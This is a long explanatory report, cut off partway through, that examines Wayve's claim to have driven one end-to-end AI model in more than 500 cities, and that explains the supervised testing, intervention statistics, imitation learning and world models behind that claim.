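# Wayve's end-to-end driving model and its claim to drive in 506 cities

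## What Wayve claims, and what "driving in a city" can mean

Wayve is a London company that develops software for self-driving cars. Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded it in 2017 while they were researchers at the University of Cambridge, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. Rather than building cars itself, Wayve licenses its AI Driver, a program that runs on a computer inside the vehicle, to carmakers. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz all plan to fit it. The Mercedes agreement of September 2026 was Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months, according to Musa's *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (2026). Under the robotaxi plan described in WebWire's *Stellantis, Wayve, and Uber Partner to Scale Robotaxis Globally*, Stellantis makes the car, Wayve supplies the driving software and Uber finds the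 passengers. By contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs its own ride service in about a dozen cities, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

Wayve counts cities because it licenses its software to carmakers. Their customers may drive anywhere in the country, or abroad on holiday, so software that needs months of preparation for each city is hard to sell for use on city streets. A ride service has less need for such wide coverage because it can open one district at a time.

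### The claim and its dates

In a company post of 9 June 2025, *Driving the World, Sight Unseen*, Wayve said it aimed to "take a single model to 500 cities by the end of 2025", with no retraining and no region-specific code. The post covered the opening legs of the AI-500 Roadshow, a programme of test drives that had reached 90 cities in 90 days. Wayve described the hours logged so far as "supervised AI driving", which means that a human sat at the wheel, ready to take over.

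On 25 February 2026, Wayve issued a press release about a $1.2 billion funding round. Among the headline points, Wayve (2026) said that within one year, on roads in Japan, Europe and North America, it had become the "first and only AV company to drive zero-shot in over 500 cities". The background notes at the end of the release contain a slightly more modest version, which replaces "drive" with "test" and describes Wayve as the first company "to test a single global AI Driver model across more than 500 cities". Neither sentence contains the word "supervised", which the release uses only for the consumer software due in 2027.

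The figure of 506 has weaker support. It appears in secondary accounts of the roadshow but can't be readily traced to a statement by Wayve. Wayve wrote "more than 500" in its February release and only "hundreds of cities" on its home page, *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*, so "more than 500" is the figure to use.

Wayve's "first and only" claim depends heavily on the qualifiers in the rest of the sentence. Tesla sells supervised driving software to car owners across North America, and they have surely used it in more than 500 towns. Wayve can claim as its own the combination of three regions, one year, one model and no tuning by city.

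Wayve's total of "cities" is a count of named places, and not all of them are large cities. The places it named in June 2025 include London, but also Schwyz, a Swiss town of some 15,000 people, and Chiyoda. If that is the best-known Chiyoda, it is a ward in central Tokyo, where Wayve already ran a fleet that collected training data. Counting this way is not improper, since small towns and mountain roads may test a driving model harder than another large grid of streets would.

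### Levels, maps and networks

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | What the software does | What the human does | Wayve's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects mistakes unprompted | "Hands off" (sold as L2+) |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request | "Eyes off" |
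| 4 | Does all the driving in set areas and conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing; the driver's seat can be empty | Driverless |

The industry itself added the plus sign in "L2+" and the two in "L2++", the term used in Wayve's agreement with Stellantis. The plus signs usually mean that an assistance system can handle junctions and city streets as well as motorway lanes, but the driver remains responsible. A level describes who is responsible for the driving and is little guide to how good the driving is. Even excellent software stays at Level 2 as long as its maker relies on a human to catch its errors. This is easy to forget with Wayve because it intends to use the same underlying model for everything from L2+ to Level 4.

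A Level 4 system is always limited to its operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its makers designed it. The best-known limit is the geofence, a digital boundary that the car will not cross. Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice president of commercial and operations, said in June 2026 that the company's cars do not "operate within a geofence", as City AM's *Wayve* reported. Yet the London rides that Uber and Wayve began that September exclude the airports, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. Both can be true, because a boundary that restricts passengers may come from an operator or a regulator rather than from the software.

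Fischer tied the missing geofence to the lack of a high-definition map, or HD map, which is a survey accurate to centimetres that records an area's lanes, kerbs, signals and signs before any car drives there on its own. The car matches what its sensors pick up against the survey to work out exactly where it is and what fixed features to expect. Somebody has to make the survey and update it as the roads change. Wayve calls its own software "mapless" in the narrow sense that it doesn't use such a survey. A car bound for an address still needs a route, of the kind that ordinary satellite navigation supplies.

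Maps of this sort developed alongside modular systems, in which engineers split the driving task into parts. Perception finds the other road users and the lanes, prediction estimates where everyone will go next, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Each part passes the next a defined output, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds, which engineers can inspect or write rules about. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network, trained as a whole, that takes in sensor data and puts out a driving plan. Engineers don't have to write a rule for every odd junction, but the reasons for a decision are harder to find. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters in a report carried by Claims Journal that Wayve's system is the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into".

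Whether to use a single network and whether to use an HD map are separate decisions, although Wayve tends to combine them in its publicity. A modular system can work without an HD map, and a single network can take one as an input. Waymo now uses end-to-end AI alongside maps and written rules.

"Zero-shot" is the term most likely to mislead. In older machine-learning research it described a system that could recognise a kind of thing that was absent from its training data. In its February release, Wayve defines the term more loosely, as performing a task in a new domain without retraining or fine-tuning on data from that domain. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of data, here data from the streets of one city. Under Wayve's definition, a city can count as zero-shot even if the original training data included some of its streets, as long as nobody then adjusted the model for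 that city. Some of the 506 cities were in the training data. Wayve reports that the system had no prior local data in 219 of them, less than half. Wayve's own figures therefore don't support City AM's statement that the company tested in more than 500 cities "without first collecting local data".

### Four readings of one sentence

Take the sentence "Wayve's software drove in Detroit". It can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

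1. The car drove somewhere in the city under supervision.
2. It did so with few interventions, an intervention being a moment when the supervising human takes control.
3. The software is good enough there for a carmaker to sell it as driver assistance.
4. The software can drive there with nobody at the wheel.

Tech Brew (2025), for example, describes a ride in Detroit during the roadshow. The car made its own decisions until it reached a construction worker in the road. The safety operator then took the controls and steered around the worker. If the claim is only that the car drove there under supervision, Detroit counts, and it would still count if the operator had taken over twenty times.

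A claim of few interventions should state how many there were and over what distance. A short drive without interventions is weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose a car covers 50 km in a city without an intervention. If interventions arise independently, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre, the chance of this is e^(−50*r*), which drops to 5% only when *r* reaches about 0.06. So, by the usual 95% standard, the drive is still compatible with software that needs help every 17 km or so. Pooling drives from hundreds of cities gives a much more reliable average, but that average can hide a few places where the software drives badly. The count also depends on the operator, because a nervous one takes over earlier than a relaxed one, often in situations the software would have handled.

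Selling driver assistance raises problems that a test drive with a professional operator does not. The buyer has no special training and will get bored, and the software has to run on hardware that a carmaker can afford to put in every car. Wayve does seem to be considering the hardware, since Driving Vision News (2026) visited its test site near Stuttgart and described an effort to keep the test cars close to series production. Fewer interventions do not necessarily make assistance safer, because a driver who has to step in every few minutes stays alert, while one who has to step in once a month may be looking at a phone when the software fails. Nissan has signed a production contract and plans to fit the system to its Elgrand van in the year ending March 2028. Yet Akashi said in mid-2026 that his team was still assessing the technology closely, which suggests that even a paying customer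 has not made up its mind about it.

Driverless operation is a different kind of claim because nobody is at the wheel to correct the car's mistakes. At the Detroit roadworks, an empty car would have had to understand the worker's gesture or stop and wait for help. The vehicle also has to change. Stellantis's plans for robotaxis include redundant systems that take over when a part fails, which a driving model cannot supply by itself. The clearest evidence that Wayve's roadshow did not establish driverless ability comes from London, where the company has run cars since 2019 but, Nordqvist reports, a licensed driver stays behind the wheel on Uber rides. The reasons may be legal as much as technical. Still, if Wayve keeps a driver in the car in the city it knows best, a visit to Schwyz cannot have shown that the car could drive there without one.

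Wayve's wording supports the weakest of these meanings, and adds that the company did not tune the model for any of the cities. That addition matters because a system that depends on a local survey would have needed a great deal of preparation for such a tour. The tour suggests that the model can at least operate on a very wide range of roads. Wayve's wording does not establish that interventions were few, since neither the June post nor the February release states a rate in its text. Reuters reports that Wayve has "successfully tested" its system in hundreds of cities, but there is no published standard for what counts as success. The February release presents suitability for sale and driving with an empty seat as plans. Consumer cars with L2+ are to come from 2027, and Level 4 vehicles for Uber's network are to follow a first launch in London. Slogans such as "any vehicle, anywhere" express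 the company's ambition and should not count as a report of results.

### What a judge of the claim has to find out

- What puts a city on the list? Wayve's two statements set no minimum distance or time, so an afternoon on the ring road and a week in the old town might both score one.
- Who chose the routes and the hours? A company that picks its own roads can avoid the worst of them without meaning to.
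- How often did the operators take over, and for what? A takeover to prevent a crash and one to spare the passengers a slow merge should not go into the same total.
- In what sense was it one model? "Single" could mean one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training sets inside a network, from spring to December. It could also mean a series of updated versions, none of them tuned to a city. Wayve adds that it distils the AI Driver from a larger foundation model, which is to say that it trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one, and this can be done more than once in a year.
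- What had the model already seen? The absence of data from a town means less if the training set was full of the town next door.
- Is the driving good compared with anything? A human on the same route would be one yardstick, and a rival's system another.
- Who apart from Wayve has checked? The company planned the drives, employed the operators and did the counting.
- What would have to be true before the operator could get out of the car, and did the roadshow measure any of it?

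## How one network turns camera images into driving

Without a detailed survey of the street, Wayve's software has to work out where it can drive from what the car's sensors detect at the time. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025), an engineer who has worked on automated driving for two decades, describes riding in a test car near Stuttgart that December. In an old town, the car came to a 90-degree left turn where parked vehicles had left barely more than one lane, and a delivery van was coming the other way. The car slowed early, kept to the right and got round without clipping the kerb or making the van brake hard.

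### From camera to steering wheel

A camera image reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A two-megapixel camera produces six million numbers per frame. The car that a Tech Brew reporter rode in had six cameras, which at that resolution would produce about 36 million numbers for each set of frames. The car also had a radar unit at the front, which measures distance and closing speed directly, whereas camera images only allow an estimate.

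The software also needs its satellite-navigation route, but that holds no information about a parked van or a blocked lane.

The network compresses all this into a much smaller set of numbers, its internal representation of the scene. Wayve has published more about how its research models do this than about how its product does. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called MILE, which drove only in a simulator. For each patch of the image, MILE estimates how far away the contents are likely to be. It uses those distances to place the features it has found in three-dimensional space, then flattens the result into a view from above. Finally, it compresses that view, the car's speed and a small picture of the route into 512 numbers, which it combines with a running summary of earlier moments.

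Engineers don't assign a meaning to any one of those numbers, but together the numbers have to preserve whatever matters for the next few seconds. In Leonberg that included the width of the gap and the approach of the van, even if a parked car hid the van for a moment. Hu (2022) writes in *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* that a driver's internal model needs to remember hidden objects, fill in missing views (as when sunlight blinds the driver), and allow for more than one possible future.

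The network uses the representation to work out how the car should move. Kendall agreed with the summary "sensor inputs, motion output" in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, gave Auto Express much the same account. Neither description makes clear whether the network plots a path for conventional control software to follow or sets the steering and speed itself. In either design, the system repeats the cycle several times a second, replacing each plan before the car has got far along it, so a car in a narrow turn can keep adjusting to an oncoming van.

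### What Wayve has disclosed

Wayve does not appear to have published the current model's size, architecture or training objective. The closest figure is Kendall's mention, in NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI*, of "billion-parameter models trained on petabytes of data" (parameters are a network's weights). He may well have meant the large foundation model rather than the smaller one that Wayve distils from it for the car.

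The missing training objective is the more serious gap. This is the formula that training tries to minimise or maximise, so it defines what counts as good driving. A model trained only to copy people will have different weaknesses from one that was also penalised for near misses, and an outsider can't tell from a smooth ride how the model was trained.

Kendall told Sequoia Capital that about 50 developers work on one main production model. He also said that Wayve trains on many combinations of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The best guide to the details is a series of papers that Wayve's researchers published between 2018 and 2022. The papers report results from small research models, and the AI Driver may have kept little of their design.

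### Learning from a supervisor's interventions

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a small electric car to follow a lane by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over. The program therefore scored higher the farther it drove without an intervention, and nobody had to define a lane for it.

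The car was a Renault Twizy on a 250-metre private road. The attempt also ended if the car went faster than 10 km/h. Its network was tiny, with four layers to process the image. The inputs were the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and the outputs were a new steering angle and a target speed.

One part of the program, the actor, chose the actions. Another part, the critic, estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Training pushed the critic's estimates towards this equation:

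Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the situation that follows, and π(*s′*) is the action the actor chooses in that situation. The discount γ makes distant rewards count for less. Kendall and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 35% of its value. When the safety driver took over, the second term dropped to zero because there was no more driving to reward. The critic therefore learned low values for actions that tended to end in a takeover, and the actor shifted towards actions with higher values.

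A car that drove straight at constant speed needed a takeover every 22.7 metres. After 35 attempts and 37 minutes of training on raw images, the model needed one takeover in its road test. After 11 attempts and 15 minutes of training, a version that first compressed the images needed none.

The program learned quickly, but the task was very easy. The road had no traffic, and when another driver wanted to use it, the team cancelled the attempt. The program also had no destination, and Kendall and colleagues point out that under such a reward a car might avoid difficult turns. They also note that interventions become rarer as driving improves, so the car has less to learn from. The program explored by adding random noise to its steering and speed, which is tolerable at walking pace on an empty road but not beside a cyclist.

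### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning avoids that danger because people supply the examples. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*, recorded about 30 hours of ordinary driving in one European city and trained a network to reproduce it. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has this general form:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

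For each recorded moment *i*, *oᵢ* is the set of camera images, *cᵢ* is a route command and *aᵢ* is the human's action. The network π, with weights θ, predicts an action from the images and the command, and *L* measures how far that prediction is from the human's action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these distances over the whole recording.

Codevilla, Müller and colleagues introduced the route command in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) because a camera image alone can't determine the right action at a junction. Suppose half the drivers at a crossroads turn left, recorded as −1, and half turn right, recorded as +1. If *L* is the squared error, predicting −1 gives errors of 0 and 4, an average of 2. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1 every time. So a network without a command minimizes its average error by driving straight on, which none of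 the drivers did.

Hawke and colleagues used one of three commands: left, right or straight on. For both speed and steering, their network put out a current value *y* and a rate of change *m*, which together form a short plan for about a second. The loss compared this plan with what the human went on to do:

Σₙ γ^(Δₙ) · ( y + m·Δₙ − aₙ )²

In this formula *aₙ* is the human's speed or steering after a delay of Δₙ, and the discount γ gives later moments less weight. Suppose the network plans to travel at 8 metres per second and slow by 2 metres per second each second. Its planned speed after half a second is 7 metres per second. If the human was driving at 6.5 metres per second at that point, that moment adds 0.25 to the loss, before the discount.

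Most driving is uneventful, so a network can score well by always going straight. The team therefore gave rarer steering angles and speeds more weight. They also had to deal with causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that correlates with the right action but doesn't cause it. A car's current speed closely predicts its speed a moment later, so a network that receives the current speed can learn to repeat it. A car driven this way never pulls away from a standstill. For their model with motion information, Hawke and colleagues randomly corrupted the speed input during training, so the network had to use the rest of the scene too.

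They tested the models on two routes of about a kilometre each in the same city. The routes were new to the models, though the training data overlapped with some sections.

| Model in Hawke and colleagues' road test | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|
| One camera, all training data | 222 |
| Three cameras | 306 |
| Three cameras and motion information | 253 |
| One camera, 75% of the data | 154 |
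| One camera, 50% of the data | 67 |
| One camera, 25% of the data | 44 |
| One camera, whole network trained from scratch on driving | 30 |

These figures exclude separate runs behind another car, where motion information did help. With it, the car stopped successfully behind the one ahead 81% of the time, compared with 65% with three cameras alone.

The last row is awkward for Wayve, which advocates end-to-end learning. In the better models, the team first trained the vision layers on labelled images and then froze them, so the driving data shaped only the rest of the network. When the whole network was trained on driving alone, the car needed help every 30 metres. Hawke and colleagues blamed the small amount of data. They had gathered it in winter but ran the tests in spring, and the models trained fully on driving did much worse in bright sunlight than in shade. Wayve's later strategy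 amounts to a bet that far more data will reverse the result. That is plausible because performance rose steeply with more data in the same test, but neither this paper nor MILE tests it.

### Why small errors grow

The team also found that a model's error on recorded data only weakly predicted how well it drove on the road. In a recording, the human driver keeps the car in position whatever the network predicts, but on the road the network's actions determine what the cameras see next.

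If the car points one degree off course, it will be 1.7 metres to one side after 100 metres, which takes about seven seconds at 50 km/h. Careful human drivers rarely drift that far, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover. The network's next prediction is then likely to be worse than usual, which takes the car even further from the situations it learned from.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who were studying imitation learning at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a limit on the damage. Take a drive of *T* decisions and suppose that each moment in trouble costs 1. Suppose too that, in the situations human drivers get into, the network makes a mistake with probability ε. Then:

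expected extra cost ≤ ε · T²

The square comes from adding up how many steps each mistake can spoil. At worst, a mistake on the first decision spoils all *T* steps, one on the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on down to one step for the last. Multiplying each count by ε and adding the results gives ε · *T*(*T* + 1)/2, which is at most ε · *T*².

At five decisions a second, the network makes 300 decisions in a minute of driving. If it makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions, the sum comes to at most 4.5 bad steps, or about a second of trouble. A ten-minute drive takes 3,000 decisions, and the limit rises to 450 bad steps, or 90 seconds. Ten times as much driving can therefore bring a hundred times as much trouble at the same error rate. If every mistake lasted only one step, the ten-minute total would be 0.3 steps.

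This worst case assumes that the car never recovers. If it always gets back on course within ten steps, the expected total for ten minutes is at most three steps and grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Improving recovery can therefore help as much as making mistakes rarer.

A safety driver also cuts mistakes short, because taking over puts the car back in a good position. The number of interventions on a supervised drive therefore shows how often the driver saw trouble starting, but it is much weaker evidence of how that trouble would have ended without a driver.

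### Teaching the car to recover

One remedy is to train on corrections. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, in which the learner drives, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and engineers add these examples to the training set before repeating the process. On public roads, safety drivers' takeovers supply similar corrections, and Hawke and colleagues called learning from them a vital direction for future work. Takeovers are imperfect lessons, though, because they show how to get out of trouble, when the bad decision may have come several seconds earlier.

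Reinforcement learning addresses the same problem by exposing the program to the results of its own actions, including its mistakes, so the program needs somewhere safe to make them. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that as early as 2018 Wayve built a network of 100,000 parameters that predicted an image of the road just 30 pixels by 3. Wayve then used its predictions as a simulator for reinforcement learning. A network that predicts how a scene will develop is called a world model, and Wayve's current one, GAIA, generates far richer scenes from several cameras.

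MILE combines a world model with imitation. It doesn't practise by trial and error. Instead, it learns from recordings to predict both the expert's next action and the scene that follows. Training makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σₜ E[ log p(oₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + log p(yₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + log p(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ) ] − Σₜ E[ KL( q(sₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁) ) ]

At each moment *t*, *hₜ* is the summary of the past and *sₜ* is the model's estimate of the current state of the scene. E is an average over the states that are likely under the model, and each log *p* increases with the probability the model assigns to the recorded data.

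- The term with *oₜ* rewards the model for reconstructing the camera image from its internal state.
- The term with *yₜ* rewards it for drawing a correct view from above, with road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. This needs labelled data, which a simulator provides for free.
- The term with *aₜ* is the imitation part, and in practice it measures the absolute difference between the predicted acceleration and steering and the expert's.
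- The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One (*q*) is the model's estimate of the scene after seeing the latest image. The other (*p*) is its forecast from the moment before, based on the action it would have chosen itself. A large gap means that the image came as a surprise, and training penalises it.

For a single number in the state, if both distributions have a variance of 1, the KL penalty is half the squared distance between their averages. A forecast of 0 followed by an estimate of 2 gives a penalty of 2, while a forecast of 1.8 would have given 0.02.

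In training, Hu and colleagues gave the action term a weight of 1, the view from above 0.1 and the KL term 0.001. Although the formula includes an image term, they set its weight to zero, so the model never had to reproduce the camera image. They also left the latest image out of the state estimate a quarter of the time, which made the model rely on its own forecast.

MILE learned to drive by copying another program, which could read the true layout of the scene from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Hu and colleagues recorded 32 hours of that program's driving in four simulated towns and tested MILE in a fifth town and in new weather. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. MILE scored 61 out of 100, compared with 47 for the best earlier method and 88 for the program it had copied.

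MILE also drove about as well when its camera view was withheld for 0.6 seconds in every two, relying on its forecasts in the gaps. Sharper images greatly reduced the number of red lights it ran, from about three per kilometre at the lowest resolution to 0.13 at full resolution. Even the full model hit another vehicle about once every four kilometres, which would be far too often on a real street.

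It is less clear how much the world model contributed. When Hu and colleagues removed the KL term, the driving score rose slightly, from 61.1 to 63.3, a difference within the margin of error. Another measure, which rewards steady driving at every moment, fell by about a fifth. They argue that the second measure is better because the driving score penalises a car for getting further along the route and meeting more hazards. That is reasonable, but MILE's headline result uses the driving score. Any simulator result also needs caution, since Hawke and colleagues found that their basic model drove significantly better in Wayve's own simulator than on the street.

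### Whether written safety checks remain

In the road experiments, the main protection was a person with access to the controls. A product needs more than that. Outsiders disagree about whether the AI Driver should have hand-written rules around it, and it is hard to establish whether it does.

Some checks would judge the driving itself, for instance by rejecting any path that passes too close to a pedestrian. Wayve's public statements suggest that it does not favor such checks. In the July 2026 Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, said that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that attempts to combine an end-to-end system with rules often "get the worst of both worlds".

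Yet Reuters also reports that Wayve's driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. The map shows the current situation and is not a stored survey of the road. From this description, it could be another output of the network or an input to a separate program that can overrule the network's choice.

Other checks look for faults, such as a dead camera or a failed processor. Engineers call this functional safety, and there are stronger signs of conventional engineering here. Kendall said that Wayve couldn't just add data and hope that errors would go away, and that the architecture had to be "functionally safe". A job advertisement on Jobera is for someone to lead this work on Wayve's driving system, including the integration of other companies' safety-critical systems. Another, on ev.careers, calls for a safety case (a structured argument, with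 evidence, that a product is safe enough) covering the first robotaxi and the products for carmakers. The advertisements show what Wayve thinks it needs, but they are weak evidence of what its product already contains. The February funding release, in the version published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, refers to a "safety-by-design architecture" without explaining the phrase.

Conventional software probably monitors for faults while the network decides how to drive. It is unclear whether any hand-written rule can override the network's decisions. If rules often did so during the test drives, a smooth ride would be partly due to them and not only to the network.

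### Sensors and computers

The cars that Tech Brew and Dickmann rode in had Wayve's second generation of hardware. At Leonberg, the car was a Ford Mustang Mach-E with cameras covering all directions and several overlapping views ahead. Wayve was adding radar, mainly at the front, and the car had no lidar. NVIDIA computing modules sat under the boot floor. Dickmann was impressed but thought the radar coverage sparse. There was no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning, conditions he considers critical for a system that depends mainly on cameras.

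The third generation will use NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor computer, which delivers up to 2,000 teraflops, or two quadrillion operations a second, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That figure is for arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, so it isn't comparable with ratings for more precise arithmetic. Just Auto reports that Wayve is aiming this platform at Level 3 and Level 4 driving in cities and on highways.

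In March, Wayve (2026) announced a robotaxi prototype based on the Nissan Leaf, ahead of a pilot with Uber planned for Tokyo from late 2026. The prototype shows what Wayve and its partners consider suitable for driverless work. It still uses no HD map, but it carries much more equipment than the 2025 cars.

| | Second-generation test cars, 2025 | Nissan Leaf robotaxi prototype, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
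| Cameras | Six on the Detroit car; full ring at Leonberg | Full 360-degree coverage |
| Radar | Front | Front and surround, including imaging radar, which gives a finer picture |
| Lidar | None at Leonberg | One, facing forward |
| Computer | NVIDIA modules in the boot at Leonberg | Two NVIDIA Thor processors |

The extra sensors could make the robotaxi better than the test cars, especially in fog or darkness. They also change what the network receives, so results from the test cars, which have fewer sensors, may not hold for the robotaxi. Wayve tries to address this by training on many sensor arrangements at once, and Kendall gives a Nissan test car as an example. Wayve showed it to journalists in Tokyo in September 2025, four months after first getting the car. Tokyo was also new to Wayve, so it is unclear how much of that time was spent adapting to the car rather than the city.

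## How the model is prepared for roads it has not seen

### Where the recordings come from

In its June 2025 post, Wayve named four places where its own fleets collect training data: London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. The rest comes from carmakers and outside fleets, which each supply a small amount. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that the sources also include dash cams and companies that operate robots, and that the data totals tens or hundreds of petabytes. In February 2026, Wayve said the data spanned more than 70 countries.

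Neither number helps much in judging the data. Wayve does not appear to have published the hours from each country, so a country where one partner's lorry drove for a week may count as much as Britain. The number of petabytes depends on the equipment, since a car with a dozen cameras records far more data per hour than a dash cam. Dash-cam footage also usually lacks a record of steering and pedal use, so anyone using it for imitation learning has to estimate the driver's actions from how the view moves.

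Even a count of the hours in Wayve's training data would indicate little about how well its model drives. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 curated hours, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day: An Open Recipe* (2026). KE:SAI reports that its own model, which has only 68 million parameters and was trained in less than a day on one eight-processor machine, outperformed Alpamayo 1 in a driving simulator.

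Choosing which recordings to train on may matter as much as collecting them. Kendall said that Wayve groups its recordings by similarity, without human labels, to find unusual ones. It also looks for situations that its system handles badly and focuses the training on them.

Wayve calls its use of partners' data "federated learning". In computer science, the term has had a narrower meaning since Google researchers introduced it in 2016. The data stay with their owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model and sends only the new weights to a central computer, which averages them:

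w = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · wₖ

Here *wₖ* is the set of weights from owner *k*, *nₖ* is the number of examples that owner holds, and *N* is the total. If a carmaker with 900 examples returns a value of 2 for some weight and another with 100 examples returns 4, the new value is 2.2. Neither carmaker has to share its recordings.

Wayve describes something looser than strict federated learning, "combining fragmented datasets into a single, intelligent model". This seems to mean that it pools its partners' recordings with its own and trains on all of them. The difference affects how far anyone can check the claim about 506 cities. If Wayve does hold the pooled data, it can search for a street and count the kilometres recorded there, whereas under strict federated learning it would have to trust each partner's count.

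### What variety can teach, and what it can't

In London, cars keep left and traffic lights show red and amber together before they turn green. A network trained only on London driving has no basis for distinguishing British conventions like these from patterns common to driving everywhere. Another thousand hours of London data won't help with this, but a few hours of data from Detroit might.

A simple calculation makes the same point. Suppose a model has to learn how much room drivers leave when they pass a cyclist. The typical gap varies between cities with a standard deviation of σ_B, and within a city it varies from one pass to the next with a standard deviation of σ_W. With *N* recordings divided equally among *K* cities, the variance of the estimated worldwide average is:

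σ_B² / K + σ_W² / N

In an invented example, the standard deviation is 20 cm between cities and 50 cm within them, and there are 10,000 recordings. If all the recordings come from one city, the variance of the estimate is 400 + 0.25, so it is typically off by about 20 cm. Collecting more recordings in that city would shrink only the 0.25. If the same 10,000 recordings are spread over 100 cities, the variance falls to 4 + 0.25 and the typical error to about 2 cm.

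The next city will differ from the worldwide average by 20 cm or so, however many other cities are in the data. The model has to infer the local habit from the scene, perhaps from the width of the lanes or the behaviour of the car in front, and it often can.

Sometimes the scene doesn't show which traffic rule applies. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, while New York City forbids it unless a sign says otherwise, yet the lights look the same. According to *Wayve: GAIA World Model Series* (2026), an unofficial summary on GitHub, the roadshow model received two labels along with its sensor data, one for the country and one for the side of the road. If that is right, the model had some help telling countries apart, though nobody wrote rules for each one. But a country label doesn't distinguish New York from Detroit, where drivers can turn right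 on red.

Variety in the training data can even do harm when a local custom reverses the usual one. At some junctions in central Melbourne, drivers turning right must wait on the left-hand side of the road, and a model would learn not to do this from nearly every recording made elsewhere.

Wayve's experience fits this picture fairly well. Kendall divides driving into safety, flow (how smooth the ride is) and utility, which covers navigation and the meaning of signs and road markings. He said that measures of safety and flow were almost uniform across countries, while utility was harder because of new languages, signs and driving cultures. These categories overlap, since misreading a priority sign is a utility problem that becomes a safety problem when another vehicle approaches.

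When Wayve brought its model to America in late 2024, the model initially drove worse without local data than it did in Britain, according to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*. Its driving improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after another 400, which brought it close to its British level. Both figures are hard to interpret because the accounts don't include the measure used. If both are relative to the same baseline, five times as much data brought a further eightfold improvement, whereas extra data usually brings diminishing returns. Something else may also have improved during the eight weeks of data collection.

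James (2025) reports in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* that early results in Germany, the next country, were three times as good as the first American ones. The model had learned to drive on the right by then, though Kendall said it had to learn not to turn right at red lights. James also reports Wayve's finding that training on British, American and German data together worked better in all three countries than training on local data alone. This is the most direct evidence that varied data helps, but the combined set may also have been larger. A fair test would keep the number of hours fixed and change only where the data came from.

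All this makes expanding to a new city in a familiar country much easier than expanding to a new country. By the time of the roadshow, Wayve had fleets collecting data in Britain, America, Germany and Japan.

### Generating the road: GAIA-1 to GAIA-3

Some events are too rare to record in any country. In the United States, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, there is one crash for every 535,000 miles of driving, and only 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree, or one such crash in about 840 million miles. Wayve addresses this with GAIA (Generative AI for Autonomy), a series of world models that generate video of driving.

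Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, treated video much as a language model treats text. Their first network divided each frame into an 18-by-32 grid and replaced each of the 576 patches with a token, one of 8,192 entries in a learned visual vocabulary. A second network, with 6.5 billion parameters, predicted these tokens one at a time. It took account of the earlier tokens, the car's speed, the curvature of its path and, optionally, a text description. Training minimised this quantity:

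−Σₜ Σᵢ log p( zₜ,ᵢ | earlier tokens, text, earlier actions )

Here *zₜ,ᵢ* is token *i* of frame *t*. The penalty is 0.7 if the network gives the true next token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability is one in a hundred. A third network, with 2.6 billion parameters, turned the predicted tokens back into smooth video.

To generate a future, the program must choose each next token. When it always took the most likely one, scenes got stuck in a loop, but when it drew from the whole vocabulary, it sometimes picked a very unlikely token that spoiled whatever followed. The team therefore had it draw from the 50 most likely tokens.

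The training data consisted of 4,700 hours of driving in London between 2019 and 2023. Hu, Russell and colleagues sampled rare conditions more often than they occurred in the data, using weights inversely proportional to the square root of how common each condition was. If 1% of the recordings showed snow, snow would make up about 9% of what the network trained on.

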